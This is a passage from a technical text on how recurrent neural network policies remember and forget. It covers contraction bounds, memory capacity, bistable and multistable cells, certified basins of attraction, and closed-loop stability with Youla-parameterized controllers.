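The register stores false readings as exactly as true ones, but they can affect the turn only if the policy reads them. If the agent reaches the junction exactly 100 steps after the cue, the policy can ignore every entry except the oldest, so no error in the corridor can affect the turn. The table compares this register with the one-state networks at a delay of 100. Each policy turns according to the sign of the value it reads, and the last two columns give the size of the smallest perturbation that can reverse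 the turn.

| Network | State entries | Cue left at the junction | Pulse in the corridor | Sustained perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0003 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ with the input filter | 1 | 0.0059 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| $\lambda = 0.99$ | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.0057 |
| $\lambda = 1$, not contracting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Register, oldest entry | 101 | 1 | none | 1 |

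If the length of the corridor varies, the cue can be in any of several register entries, so the policy has to search all of them. A false reading as large as the cue can then cause a wrong decision for as long as it remains in the register. The register is also large. With 111 numbers per observation, storing 101 steps takes 11,211 entries, although the task requires the agent to remember only one bit.

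### The gain needed to hold a value

When the agent may need the cue at any moment, the output has to keep reflecting it, and the incremental gain limits how long that can last. Suppose two runs start from the same state, their observations differ by $c$ at one step only, and their outputs then differ by at least $D$ for $m$ steps. The total output difference is at least $\sqrt{mD^2}$ and the total input difference is $c$, so

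$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{D\sqrt m}{c}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \le \left(\frac{\gamma c}{D}\right)^2.$$

This argument does not depend on contraction, so it applies to every network with a finite gain. With a certified gain of 10, a network can hold an output difference as large as the cue for at most 100 steps. Holding it for 10,000 steps requires a gain of at least 100, and a network with a finite gain cannot hold it indefinitely.

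The bound is tight when the output is the largest of the last $N$ readings. If one reading rises by $c$ above a constant background, the output rises by $c$ for $N$ steps, so the gain is at least $\sqrt N$. It is no higher, because the output error at any step is at most the largest perturbation among the last $N$ readings, and each perturbation can count in at most $N$ steps. A long hold requires a large gain, but a long delay alone does not. For example, reading the oldest entry of a register has a gain of 1 however long the register is, because the cue affects the output at only one step.

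For a contracting network with a small overshoot, the contraction rate limits memory much more strictly than the gain does. The network $h_{t+1} = 0.95h_t + o_t$, which has a gain of 20, holds a tenth of the cue for 45 steps, whereas the gain bound would allow 40,000.

### Replacing the network with a window of recent inputs

Because old inputs lose their influence, a contracting network behaves almost like one that receives only recent inputs. Miller and Hardt make this precise by comparing a network with a truncated copy that starts from a hidden state of zero $k$ steps ago. They assume that the update shrinks distances by the factor $\lambda$ at every step, that it maps a zero state and zero input to zero, and that inputs have size at most $B$. The full network's hidden state is then never larger than $LB/(1-\lambda)$. This is also the largest possible difference between the two copies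 when the truncated one starts, and it shrinks by $\lambda^k$ over the next $k$ steps. If the readout has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, the two outputs therefore differ by at most $\epsilon$ once

$$k \;\ge\; \log_{1/\lambda}\!\left(\frac{L_g L B}{(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon}\right).$$

With $L_g = L = B = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the window is 8 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, 66 for 0.9, 149 for 0.95 and 917 for 0.99. The window does not depend on the length of the sequence. If a task requires an observation from before the window, that observation can change the network's output by at most the tolerance.

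For a network that contracts only with an overshoot, the formula's numerator also includes $K$, which follows from the inequality that adds up the effects of individual perturbations. For the register with 101 entries and $\lambda = 0.95$, the formula then gives 249 steps, while the true window is 101.

Miller and Hardt also extend the result to training. They start the full and truncated networks from the same weights and train both by gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as $1/t$. After $N$ training steps, the outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ if $k$ is at least of order $\log(N^\beta/\epsilon)$, where their bound on $\beta$ grows as $(1-\lambda)^{-3}$. Because $\beta$ multiplies the logarithm of $N$, the required window can be very long when $\lambda$ is near 1. In simulations with random data and the $1/t$ schedule, the gap between the two networks' weights grew roughly as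 predicted, but the bound failed with larger steps.

The proof relies on vanishing gradients, which also make long delays hard to learn. The derivative of the hidden state with respect to an observation $T$ steps earlier is at most $K L\lambda^T$, and gradient descent uses this derivative to adjust how the network stores the cue. At $\lambda = 0.95$, $K = L = 1$ and a delay of 100, the bound is about 0.0059. Training may therefore not find a readout that recovers the cue, even when one exists.

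Miller and Hardt conclude that if stable and unstable networks do equally well on a task, then either the task does not need long-term memory or the unstable network lacks it. They do not claim that recurrent networks are superfluous. Implementing the truncated network as an ordinary feedforward one multiplies the number of weights by $k$, unless its layers share them.

### Memory capacity

The number of state entries also limits how much of an input stream the network can recall. Jaeger, who introduced the echo state property, measured this with independent random inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. For each delay $k$, a linear readout tries to reproduce the input from $k$ steps earlier. Its score is the squared correlation between its output and that input, so a score of 1 means perfect recall. The memory capacity is the sum of the scores over all delays, and Jaeger showed that it is at most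 $N$ for a network with $N$ state entries.

We can choose coordinates in which the $N$ entries are uncorrelated with one another and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The score for delay $k$ is then the sum of the entries' squared correlations with the input $k$ steps ago. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, together they explain at most all of an entry's variance, so each entry's squared correlations with all past inputs add up to at most 1. With $N$ entries, the scores for all delays add up to at most $N$.

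The register reaches this limit, with a score of 1 for each of $N$ delays and 0 for all others. The one-state network $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + o_t$ always has a capacity of 1, and its score at delay $k$ is $(1-\lambda^2)\lambda^{2k}$. Moving $\lambda$ closer to 1 spreads this capacity over more delays. At a delay of 100, the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a score of only 0.0037.

This limit still allows a single entry to remember a single cue. In the corridor, the later readings are all 0, so the entry has nothing else to store. The limit applies when every reading brings new information.

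It also applies only to linear readouts. If every reading is 0 or 1, the network $h_{t+1} = \tfrac12(h_t + o_t)$ stores the readings as the binary digits of its hidden state, most recent first. It contracts with $\lambda = 0.5$, yet a readout that extracts individual digits can recover the last 53 readings in double precision. Recovering the reading from 30 steps ago requires distinguishing states that differ by about $5\times10^{-10}$, so even a tiny error in a recent reading can destroy it.

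### Which maps remain possible

The functions from input history to output that survive these limits belong to a class that engineers studied long before modern neural networks. They are the maps with fading memory, which Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, define with a weight $w$ that decreases to zero with age. The present outputs for two signals must be close whenever the largest weighted difference between the signals,

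$$\sup_{s \ge 0}\; w(s)\,\|o_{t-s} - \tilde o_{t-s}\|,$$

is small enough. They prove that a stable linear system followed by a polynomial readout can approximate any such map to any accuracy. The approximation holds for all time, on signals with limited size and rate of change. The theorem does not say how large the linear system has to be.

For discrete time, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018), in *Echo state networks are universal*, prove that echo state networks can approximate every fading-memory map on bounded inputs. They also show that if a continuous update keeps the hidden state in a bounded region and shrinks distances there by a fixed factor, the resulting map from inputs to states has fading memory. But their approximation theorem does not guarantee that the approximating networks themselves forget. Gonon and Ortega (2020), in *Fading memory echo state networks are universal*, prove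 that the approximating networks can be chosen to forget. They first replace the target map with one that depends on finitely many recent inputs, then build a network whose layers pass each input along as in a shift register. A small neural network copies the value at each stage, and another computes the output from all the copies.

Information in this network moves only forward through its stages, so two copies with the same inputs reach identical states once the old inputs have left the last stage. Its recurrent weights also pass the diagonal test for contraction, since a metric can give the later stages as little weight as needed. Contracting networks can therefore approximate every fading-memory map on bounded inputs. But the proof gets longer memory by adding state entries, as the shift register does, and the overshoot constant may be very large.

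Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) are equally expressive. Revay and colleagues show that they include shift registers with a nonlinear readout and linear systems with a static nonlinearity at the input or output. With enough states and neurons, a REN can store a window of recent inputs and use the activations within one step to approximate any continuous function of them. Prescribing a gain limit $\gamma$ shrinks the set of functions a REN can represent, because the bound on holding a value then applies with that $\gamma$.

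Fading memory is a weaker requirement than contraction at a given rate. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that, on bounded inputs, a map that has fading memory for one weight has it for all weights, so the property does not determine how fast the map forgets. Recalling the input from exactly 100 steps ago is a fading-memory map, and so is recalling it from a million steps ago. Each has a contracting network that approximates it.

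A map with fading memory cannot hold a value until some unknown later time. Boyd and Chua's example is a peak detector, whose output is the highest input so far. Suppose the input is 0 except for one brief pulse of height 1. The detector's output is 0 before the pulse and 1 forever after. Any map with fading memory outputs some constant $y_0$ before the pulse and returns towards $y_0$ long after it. No $y_0$ is closer than one half to both 0 and 1, so the map's error is at least about one half at some point. Adding more states does not remove this error. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, describe circuits with fading memory as a very wide class that nevertheless excludes circuits with truly nonlinear behaviour.

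## Networks with several stable states

A contracting network cannot hold a value indefinitely, because any difference between two hidden states fades over time. The main alternative is a network with several stable states, each representing one fact. Errors shrink only near each stable state, so the network can hold a fact indefinitely and still discard small errors.

### A cell that stores one bit

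The simplest example has a single number as its hidden state:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t + o_t).$$

If the readings are 0, the update leaves 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575 unchanged. The slope of the update at 0 is 2, so a small deviation from 0 doubles at each step. At the other two values the slope is $2(1 - 0.9575^2) \approx 0.17$, so a small error shrinks about sixfold per step. Every positive starting state converges to +0.9575 and every negative one to −0.9575. The set of starting states that lead to a given stable state is its basin of attraction. Two copies that start in different basins end up 1.915 apart and stay there for as long as the readings are 0, so the cell is neither contracting nor δISS.

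If a pulse of −1 arrives when the cell has settled at +0.9575, the hidden state falls to 0.72, and three clean readings bring it back to within 0.01 of its old value. From +0.9575, a pulse $o$ moves the state to $\tanh(1.915 + o)$. If $o$ is below −1.915, the new state is negative and lies in the other basin, so clean readings drive it to −0.9575, where it stays.

A sustained perturbation can move the hidden state into the other basin even if it is much smaller than the single pulse needed to do so. If the reading stays at $-c$, a positive stable state must satisfy $h = \tanh(2h - c)$, or $c = 2h - \tanh^{-1}(h)$. The right side has a maximum of about 0.533, at $h = 1/\sqrt2$. For any larger $c$ there is no positive stable state, and the hidden state drifts down into the other basin.

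| Constant false reading | Consecutive steps needed to flip the memory |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | never flips |
| −0.55 | 26 |
| −0.6 | 12 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 2 |
| −2 | 1 |

If the fault ends before the last of these steps, the state is still positive and returns to +0.9575.

### A threshold instead of a decay rate

Contraction guarantees recovery from a corruption of any size. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the effect of a pulse of 1,000 falls below 0.01 within 17 steps. The bistable cell recovers only from pulses smaller than a threshold, and larger ones cause a permanent error. Recovery also takes longer as the pulse gets closer to the threshold. After a pulse of −1.9, the cell needs nine clean readings to come within 0.01 of its old value, and each halving of the gap to the threshold adds about one more.

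In return, the cell solves the T-maze at any length. Suppose it starts at 0, receives a cue of +1 for left or −1 for right, and turns according to the sign of its hidden state. If a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ opposes a left cue at every step, the state after the cue is $\tanh(1-\varepsilon)$. The state then grows at every later step if and only if this value exceeds one half, so the turn is correct for $\varepsilon$ below 0.45 at any corridor length. At a delay of 100, the limits were 0.0099 for the summing network and 0.0003 for the contracting network with $\lambda = 0.95$. To reverse the turn, a pulse must exceed 1.52 if it arrives immediately after the cue, or 1.915 once the cell has settled.

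The threshold blocks true cues as well as false ones. If the cue arrives late and an earlier reading was wrong by only 0.01, the cell amplifies that error to about 0.95 within ten steps. A true cue of −1 then fades like any other pulse of −1. In a maze with several corridors and a new cue in each, every new cue would have to exceed 1.915 to replace the old one. Clipping the readings to between −0.5 and 0.5 would prevent faults from flipping a settled cell, but it would also prevent later cues from doing so.

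### Bistable cells in trained networks

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, built a trainable cell on this principle. Some biological neurons can settle at either of two levels of activity, depending on their past inputs, and the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) imitates them:

$$h_{t+1} = c_t\, h_t + (1-c_t)\tanh(U o_t + a_t h_t).$$

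The gate $c_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the state changes, and $a_t$, between 0 and 2, sets the feedback strength. Both depend on the current reading and the cell's own state. Vecoven and colleagues prove that when both are constant, the cell has one stable state for $a \le 1$ and two for $a > 1$, at least for inputs near zero. The simple cell above is the limiting case $c = 0$, $a = 2$. In a variant called nBRC, the gates also depend on the other cells in the layer.

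The gate $c$ changes the pulse threshold but not the sustained one. With $a = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, a pulse must be below −3.83 to flip the cell. With $c$ above about 0.51, no single pulse can flip it, because the tanh term can pull the state down by at most $1 - c$. The stable states under a constant reading don't depend on $c$, so a sustained reading below −0.533 still flips the cell, but more slowly when $c$ is larger. Small errors also fade more slowly, since each step multiplies them by 0.58 for $c = 0.5$ and by 0.92 for $c = 0.9$.

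These figures hold for fixed gates, but in the trained cell a false reading can also change the gates. If it pushes both $c_t$ and $a_t$ close to 0, the new state depends almost entirely on that reading, and the cell loses its old memory in one step. The cell replaces an old cue with a new one in the same way, so a network that has learned to accept new cues can also accept a false reading that resembles one.

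Vecoven and colleagues trained networks to output the first number of a sequence after receiving many more random numbers. All the numbers come from the same normal distribution with variance 1, so the network must learn to ignore later numbers as large as the one it stores. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of about 1.

| Sequence length | BRC | nBRC | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
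| 5 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 1.04 |
| 600 | 0.158 | 0.0005 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

The GRU's failure at length 600 is at least partly due to training. When the number to remember could appear anywhere in the training sequence, so that some examples needed only a short memory, the GRU's error on the original task fell to 0.04. Bistable cells did not need these easier examples. On short sequences, the standard cells were slightly more accurate. The same pattern appeared when the networks classified handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time. The GRU reached 98.8% accuracy and the BRC 97.0%, but with 300 black pixels added at the end, the GRU fell to 10.8%, about chance level, while the BRC reached 97.6%.

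### Several stable states in reinforcement learning

Standard cells can acquire several stable states too. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) measured this during training in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*. They started each network from hidden states produced by different input sequences, fed it the same constant input for thousands of steps, and counted the distinct end states. Standard networks usually began training with one. On tasks that need long memory, the error began to fall only when the count rose.

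In a T-maze with a corridor of length 200, agents learned to estimate the future reward of each action with a GRU. Their rewards rose with the number of end states counted. This is a correlation, and the count can include slow forgetting as if it were permanent memory. It treats two states as different if they are more than 0.0001 apart after a fixed time, which was 2,000 steps in the tests on remembering numbers. A contracting network with $\lambda = 0.999$ would still retain 14% of any difference by then.

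The warmup procedure in the paper's title is a more direct test. Before ordinary training, about 100 gradient steps adjust the weights to increase the number of end states. On the T-maze of length 200, all but one of the warmed-up networks reached the optimal policy before any network with ordinary initial weights. The exception was an LSTM whose initial weights already favour long memory, which did poorly with or without warmup.

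On digit recognition without a long delay, warmup did not help, and it made the LSTM and GRU worse. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to a loss of precision, since a network that stores information only in a limited number of stable states cannot represent finely graded values. They therefore divide each recurrent layer in two and warm up only one half, while the other half keeps a fading but more detailed memory. This design was among the best on all four of their supervised tasks for the LSTM, the GRU and a simpler gated cell.

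In his 2021 master's thesis, *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning*, De Geeter tested how far such memory extends beyond its training conditions. He trained 16 GRU agents and 16 nBRC agents on a T-maze with a corridor of length 10, then tested them without further training on corridors of length up to 100,000. Nearly all the nBRC agents still turned the correct way in the longest corridor, but the GRU agents often began to fail beyond some length. In one GRU agent, the hidden states for the two cues merged after about 1,000 steps.

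He also corrupted the memory directly. In an nBRC agent with only three hidden units, one unit settled near +1 or −1 depending on the cue. Halfway along a corridor of length 100, he overwrote that unit with the opposite value. A second unit moved to match it, while the third, which has the same value in both stable states, did not change. The network settled in its other stable state, and the agent turned the wrong way. When he instead changed the two units that signalled the junction, the agent tried to turn in the middle of the corridor until those units recovered, and then behaved normally. The policy recovered from the second error but not the first because only the first moved the network into another basin.

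### Cycles in the hidden state

A stable memory can be a repeating cycle instead of a fixed point. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, an agent played many episodes in the same maze or game level. The environment reset after each episode but the hidden state did not, so the agent could use what it had learned earlier. The mazes had 100 cells, about 30% of them blocked, and the agent saw only the 3×3 area around it. The policies used plain recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, trained with either policy gradients or gradient-free evolution strategies. Once an agent had learned a level, its hidden state repeated the same closed loop in every episode, with a different loop for each level and route.

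In the noise tests described earlier, the state returned to the same loop in the mazes and most of the games. The two exceptions were Bossfight and Bigfish, where it settled again in only some of the levels. The paper attributes this to enemies, projectiles and other fish moving independently of the agent, so that the observations do not repeat regularly enough to pull the hidden state back.

The evidence for recovery is mostly plotted trajectories. The plots show only the few directions in which the undisturbed run varied most, so they could miss an error in another direction. A second test followed pairs of runs that began a tiny distance apart and averaged the logarithm of the growth of that distance over 1,000 steps. The average was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks. But because the initial distance was tiny, the test doesn't show how large a disturbance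 the loop can withstand. The average also hides any temporary growth, since it depends only on the first and last distances.

Another experiment shows that a network can settle into a different loop after a large disturbance. The researchers started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed every copy the same recorded cycle of observations. After 1,000 steps, many copies had settled into stable loops, but not all into the same one, and most of these loops produced actions that did not match the recorded ones. The network was therefore not contracting over all its states. Corrupted observations that moved the hidden state into the basin of a wrong loop could make the policy act wrongly even when later observations were correct.

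These results are observed but not proven. The paper proves that a hidden state converges to a single loop under periodic observations if it stays in a contractive region, which is a region that no permitted observation can make the state leave and in which each update shrinks distances by a fixed factor below 1. But the theorem assumes that such a region exists. As evidence, the researchers examined 50 successive points on the loop of one GRU agent, ignored the observations, and treated the update as a differential equation. At every point, all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian had negative real parts. This does not establish contraction for a network that runs in discrete steps. An update that multiplies errors by −1.5 would pass the test, although the errors grow by half at each step. Eigenvalues at separate points also do not rule out growth along the whole sequence, as the earlier example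 with a matrix and its transpose showed.

### Certifying a basin

For the bistable cell, a contractive region is easy to prove. Take all hidden states between $r$ and 1, for some positive $r$, and suppose no reading exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size. The next state is at least $\tanh(2r - \varepsilon)$, so it stays in the region if

$$\varepsilon \le 2r - \tanh^{-1}(r).$$

Since the next state is at least $r$, the slope of the update is at most $2(1-r^2)$. If this bound is below 1, the update contracts at that rate within the region, with $K = 1$.

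| Lower edge $r$ | Largest permitted reading | Contraction rate $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The earlier bounds on accumulated error and recovery time apply within the region. Certifying larger readings gives a slower contraction rate, which reaches 1 at the limit of 0.533. The guarantee also requires the cue to have already brought the state into the region. If a later observation is meant to change the memory, it must fall outside the permitted readings, so the certificate must depend on a stated difference between cues and errors, such as their size.

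Larger networks need a systematic method. A standard tool is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the stable state and falls along every run nearby. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) points out that such a function may prove only that some basin exists, without giving its size. It proposes a certificate proving that a chosen set of starting states lies inside the basin.

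La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, compute a region of this type for networks with tanh-like activations. They solve matrix inequalities to find an ellipsoid around a stable state such that every run starting inside it stays inside and converges to that state. Conditions for global stability, which they consider often too conservative to be useful, cannot hold for a network with two stable states. But their method assumes that the stable state is at zero and that each activation is steepest there. The memories of the bistable cell lie where tanh is nearly flat, so shifting the coordinates to put one of them at zero violates the slope assumption, and the method would need to be adapted.

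Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) review the existing methods in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*. They report that matrix inequalities require a lot of computation for networks with many neurons and generally underestimate the basin of attraction. Neural networks can represent more flexible Lyapunov functions, but training enforces the required decrease only at a finite number of points, and a later proof usually covers a smaller region.

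Harting and colleagues instead build the basin into the network, much as a direct parameterization builds in contraction. They learn a Lyapunov function $V$ together with the dynamics and correct the dynamics at every point so that $V$ decreases at a prescribed rate. The basin is exactly the set where $V < 1$. Their model runs in continuous time, has one stable state and receives no observations. A policy with several memories would need one such basin for each, and a proof that the state stays inside it while corrupted readings arrive, because observations can push the state out of a basin computed without them. In the bistable cell, the basin of +0.9575 without observations contains every positive state, yet a constant reading of −0.55 drives the state out of it in 26 steps.

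## The policy in a loop with its environment

The bounds on hidden-state error hold only while the clean and corrupted runs have the same true observations. A corrupted action can make those observations differ by moving the environment to a different state. Because the policy and its environment feed into each other, an error disappears only if the closed loop they form forgets it.

### A forgetting policy in an unstable loop

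Consider an environment with a single state $x$ that drifts away from its target of 0 by 20% per step. The policy reads $x$, updates the halving network, and pushes against its hidden state with strength $k$:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - k\,h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + x_t.$$

The policy contracts with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $K = 1$ for every $k$, because $k$ does not appear in its update. The loop behaves differently. Its errors grow or shrink according to the eigenvalues of

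$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -k\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which solve $z^2 - 1.7z + 0.6 + k = 0$. Both have absolute value below 1 exactly when $k$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

| $k$ | Largest eigenvalue in absolute value | Error in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | grows |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | grows |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | never fades |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | fades |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | fades slowly |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | oscillates forever |
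| 0.5 | 1.05 | oscillates and grows |

Below 0.1 the policy pushes too weakly to hold the environment. Above 0.4 it pushes hard using a hidden state that is already out of date, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

Even a stable loop can recover much more slowly than the policy alone. Suppose the loop is at rest with $k = 0.2$ and the sensor gives one false reading of 0.1. If the false reading did not affect later observations, the error in the hidden state would fall below 0.01 within 4 steps. In the loop, the hidden state falls to 0.005 after two steps, but by then the policy has pushed the environment to −0.034. The sensor correctly measures this displacement, and the hidden state swings to −0.077 four steps later. It does not settle within 0.01 of zero until step 21. With $k = 0.5$, the same false reading starts an oscillation that doubles in size about every 15 steps.

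### The small-gain condition

The small-gain argument behind R2DNs also works for a policy and its environment, if the policy reacts weakly enough. Let $\gamma_\pi$ be the incremental gain of the policy from observations to actions, and $\gamma_E$ that of the environment from actions to true observations. Compare two runs of the loop that start in the same state, one of them with perturbations $\delta$. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the square root of the sum of squares over all steps so far, we have

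$$\|\Delta o\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \gamma_E\|\Delta a\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \gamma_E\gamma_\pi\|\Delta o\|.$$

If $\gamma_E\gamma_\pi < 1$, rearranging gives

$$\|\Delta a\| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_\pi}{1-\gamma_E\gamma_\pi}\,\|\delta\|.$$

The loop amplifies the policy's own reaction by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma_E\gamma_\pi)$. *React to Surprises* includes the corresponding result that the loop contracts if the policy and the environment both contract and the product of their gains is below 1.

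The small-gain condition cannot apply to the environment above, because an unstable environment has no finite gain. If the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the environment settles by itself. Its gain is then $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ and the policy's is $2|k|$, so the small-gain condition requires $|k| < 0.1$. The earlier condition for two contracting networks that feed each other gives the same limit. The loop is actually stable for $k$ between −0.1 and 0.6. The small-gain limit is therefore exact for negative $k$, where the policy pushes the environment further in the direction it is already going. For positive $k$ the limit is six times too strict, because the condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback.

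This strictness limits performance. If a constant wind adds $w$ to the environment at every step, the state settles at $w/(0.2+2k)$, which is $5w$ without a policy. The largest $k$ that the small-gain condition allows only halves this, while $k = 0.3$ reduces it to $1.25w$ and still keeps the loop stable.

### Stable loops with policies that never forget

A loop can forget even if its policy does not. Take the environment $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + a_t + w$ with an unknown constant wind $w$, and let the policy add up its readings:

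$$h_{t+1} = h_t + x_t, \qquad a_t = -k\,h_t.$$

This is the summing network from the corridor example, which never discards an error by itself, but the loop is stable for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5. If a false reading shifts the sum, the policy pushes the environment off target, and later readings bring the sum back.

Engineers call this integral control, and they use it because it removes the effect of the wind completely. The sum stops changing only when $x = 0$, and it then equals $w/k$, the value that cancels the wind. A forgetting policy cannot remove the effect completely, because its hidden state decays toward zero unless the readings stay nonzero. With $h_{t+1} = 0.9h_t + x_t$ and $k = 0.2$, the environment settles at $0.4w$ instead of 0.

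### Environments that no contracting policy can stabilize

For some environments, a policy that forgets cannot work at all. Consider one in continuous time with two internal states:

$$\dot x_1 = 2x_1 + a, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + a, \qquad y = \tfrac13(x_1 + 2x_2).$$

Control engineers summarize it by its transfer function, which gives the factor by which the environment multiplies an action of the form $e^{st}$:

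$$P(s) = \frac{s-1}{(s-2)(s+1)}.$$

The poles, 2 and −1, are the rates at which the internal states grow or decay without any action. The zero at 1 means that an action growing like $e^t$ can have no effect on the reading. The system also has a zero at infinity, because the reading barely responds to very fast actions.

Youla, Bongiorno and Lu published the relevant theorem, the parity interlacing principle, in 1974. As stated in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), a linear system has a stabilizing controller that is itself stable if and only if an even number of real poles lies between each pair of real unstable zeros. Here only one pole, at 2, lies between the zeros at 1 and infinity, so every controller that stabilizes this environment must itself be unstable.

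A short argument proves this case. Write the controller as $a = -\frac{N(s)}{D(s)}\,y$. If it is stable, all the roots of $D$ have negative real parts, so we can take $D(s)$ to be positive for every $s \ge 0$. The growth rates of errors in the loop are the roots of

$$\varphi(s) = (s-2)(s+1)\,D(s) + (s-1)\,N(s).$$

At $s = 1$ the second term vanishes and $\varphi(1) = -2D(1) < 0$. The degree of $N$ is at most that of $D$, so for large $s$ the first term dominates and $\varphi$ is positive. Therefore $\varphi$ crosses zero at some $s > 1$, and the loop has an error that grows faster than $e^t$.

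The obstacle remains if the policy acts in discrete steps. With one action every 0.1 seconds, the sampled environment has a zero at about 1.105 and a pole at about 1.221, and the same argument applies between 1.105 and infinity.

*Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (2026) uses the principle to decide whether one controller can stabilize two different systems, which matters when the environment is not known exactly. One of its cases has the same pattern, with zeros at 1 and infinity and a pole between them at about 5.8, so no single linear controller can stabilize both systems.

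The theorem is about linear controllers, but it also limits what neural networks can do near a resting point. If a smooth contracting policy holds a smooth environment at rest, small errors near the resting point follow the linear approximations of both. Contraction requires the powers of the policy's Jacobian to shrink at least as fast as $K\lambda^t$, so the policy's linear approximation is a stable controller. If the environment's linear approximation violates the parity condition, some errors grow in the linearized loop, and the resting point is unstable. No smooth contracting network that sees only the readings can therefore balance such an environment at rest, whatever its size or training. The same holds for a network with several stable states once it has settled near one of them, since it contracts there too. The argument does not rule out a policy that keeps the environment moving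 in a small region around the target, or one with a corner in its activation exactly at the resting point.

A policy can get around the obstacle if it also receives its own actions as input. For the environment above, a suitable controller keeps estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ of the two states:

$$\dot{\hat x}_1 = 2\hat x_1 + a + 9\,(y - \hat y), \qquad \dot{\hat x}_2 = -\hat x_2 + a, \qquad a = -3\hat x_1,$$

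where $\hat y = \frac13(\hat x_1 + 2\hat x_2)$ is the reading it expects. If two copies receive the same readings and the same actions, their difference has the eigenvalues −1 and −1, so the network contracts. If each copy instead computes its own action, the eigenvalues are −7 and 2. As a map from readings to actions, the controller is unstable, as the theorem demands. The real loop is nevertheless stable, because the environment receives the same actions as the estimates and the readings correct whatever difference remains. For the many recurrent policies that receive their previous action as an input, a proof that the network contracts therefore says little about how long a false reading affects their behaviour.

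### Reacting only to surprises

That controller is a special case of a construction that Youla and Kučera found independently in the 1970s. The construction starts with an observer, which predicts the next reading, and a base controller that already stabilizes the environment. A trainable network then adds a correction to the base controller's action. The network receives the surprise, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings, instead of the reading itself.

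For a linear environment $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t + w_t$ with readings $y_t = Cx_t + \delta_t$, the whole policy is

$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + Ba_t + R\,(y_t - C\hat x_t), \qquad a_t = -G\hat x_t + Q(s)_t, \qquad s_t = y_t - C\hat x_t.$$

The matrices $R$ and $G$ make both $A - RC$ and $A - BG$ stable, and $Q$ is the trainable network, known as the Youla parameter. Subtracting the observer from the environment gives an equation for the estimation error $e_t = x_t - \hat x_t$:

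$$e_{t+1} = (A - RC)\,e_t + w_t - R\,\delta_t, \qquad s_t = C e_t + \delta_t.$$

The action cancels, so the surprises depend on the disturbances and sensor errors but not on the output of $Q$. This means $Q$ is not part of any loop. Errors pass from the observer to $Q$ and then to the stabilized environment, and this chain contracts if each part does, however large a gain training gives $Q$.

The first environment in this section, with $A = 1.2$ and $B = C = 1$, shows the difference when $G = R = 0.7$. If the trainable part is $-q\,s_t$, the environment follows $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + (0.7 - q)\,e_t$ when the sensor is accurate, with $e_{t+1} = 0.5e_t$, and the loop is stable for every $q$. If the trainable part instead uses the reading, as $-q\,y_t$, the loop is stable only for $q$ between −0.5 and 1.5.

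A stable loop can still react strongly to a false reading. A single false reading of 0.1 moves this environment by at most 0.049 when $q = 0$, but by 1.0 at the next step when $q = 10$. The error fades at the same rate of 0.5 in both cases, but a designer still has to limit the gain of $Q$ to keep the first reaction small.

*React to Surprises* restates an earlier theorem by the same authors for linear environments. Every contracting $Q$ with a finite gain gives a contracting loop with a finite gain, and every policy that achieves such a loop can be written in this form with such a $Q$. Even the integral controller can be written this way. As a map from readings to actions it never forgets, but the $Q$ that represents it is contracting. A recurrent equilibrium network can serve as $Q$, and because a formula turns any vector of unconstrained numbers into a contracting network, gradient descent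 can search over stabilizing policies without leaving that set. The resulting policy is called a Youla-REN.

The paper also explains why the stability of the base controller is a mild requirement here. The controller receives the true action as an input, so only $A - RC$ has to be stable. Without that input, the requirement would apply to $A - BG - RC$, which is the restrictive condition behind the parity theorem. (The paper prints $A - RC$, in its own symbols, for both cases, which appears to be a slip.)

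### Nonlinear environments with hidden states

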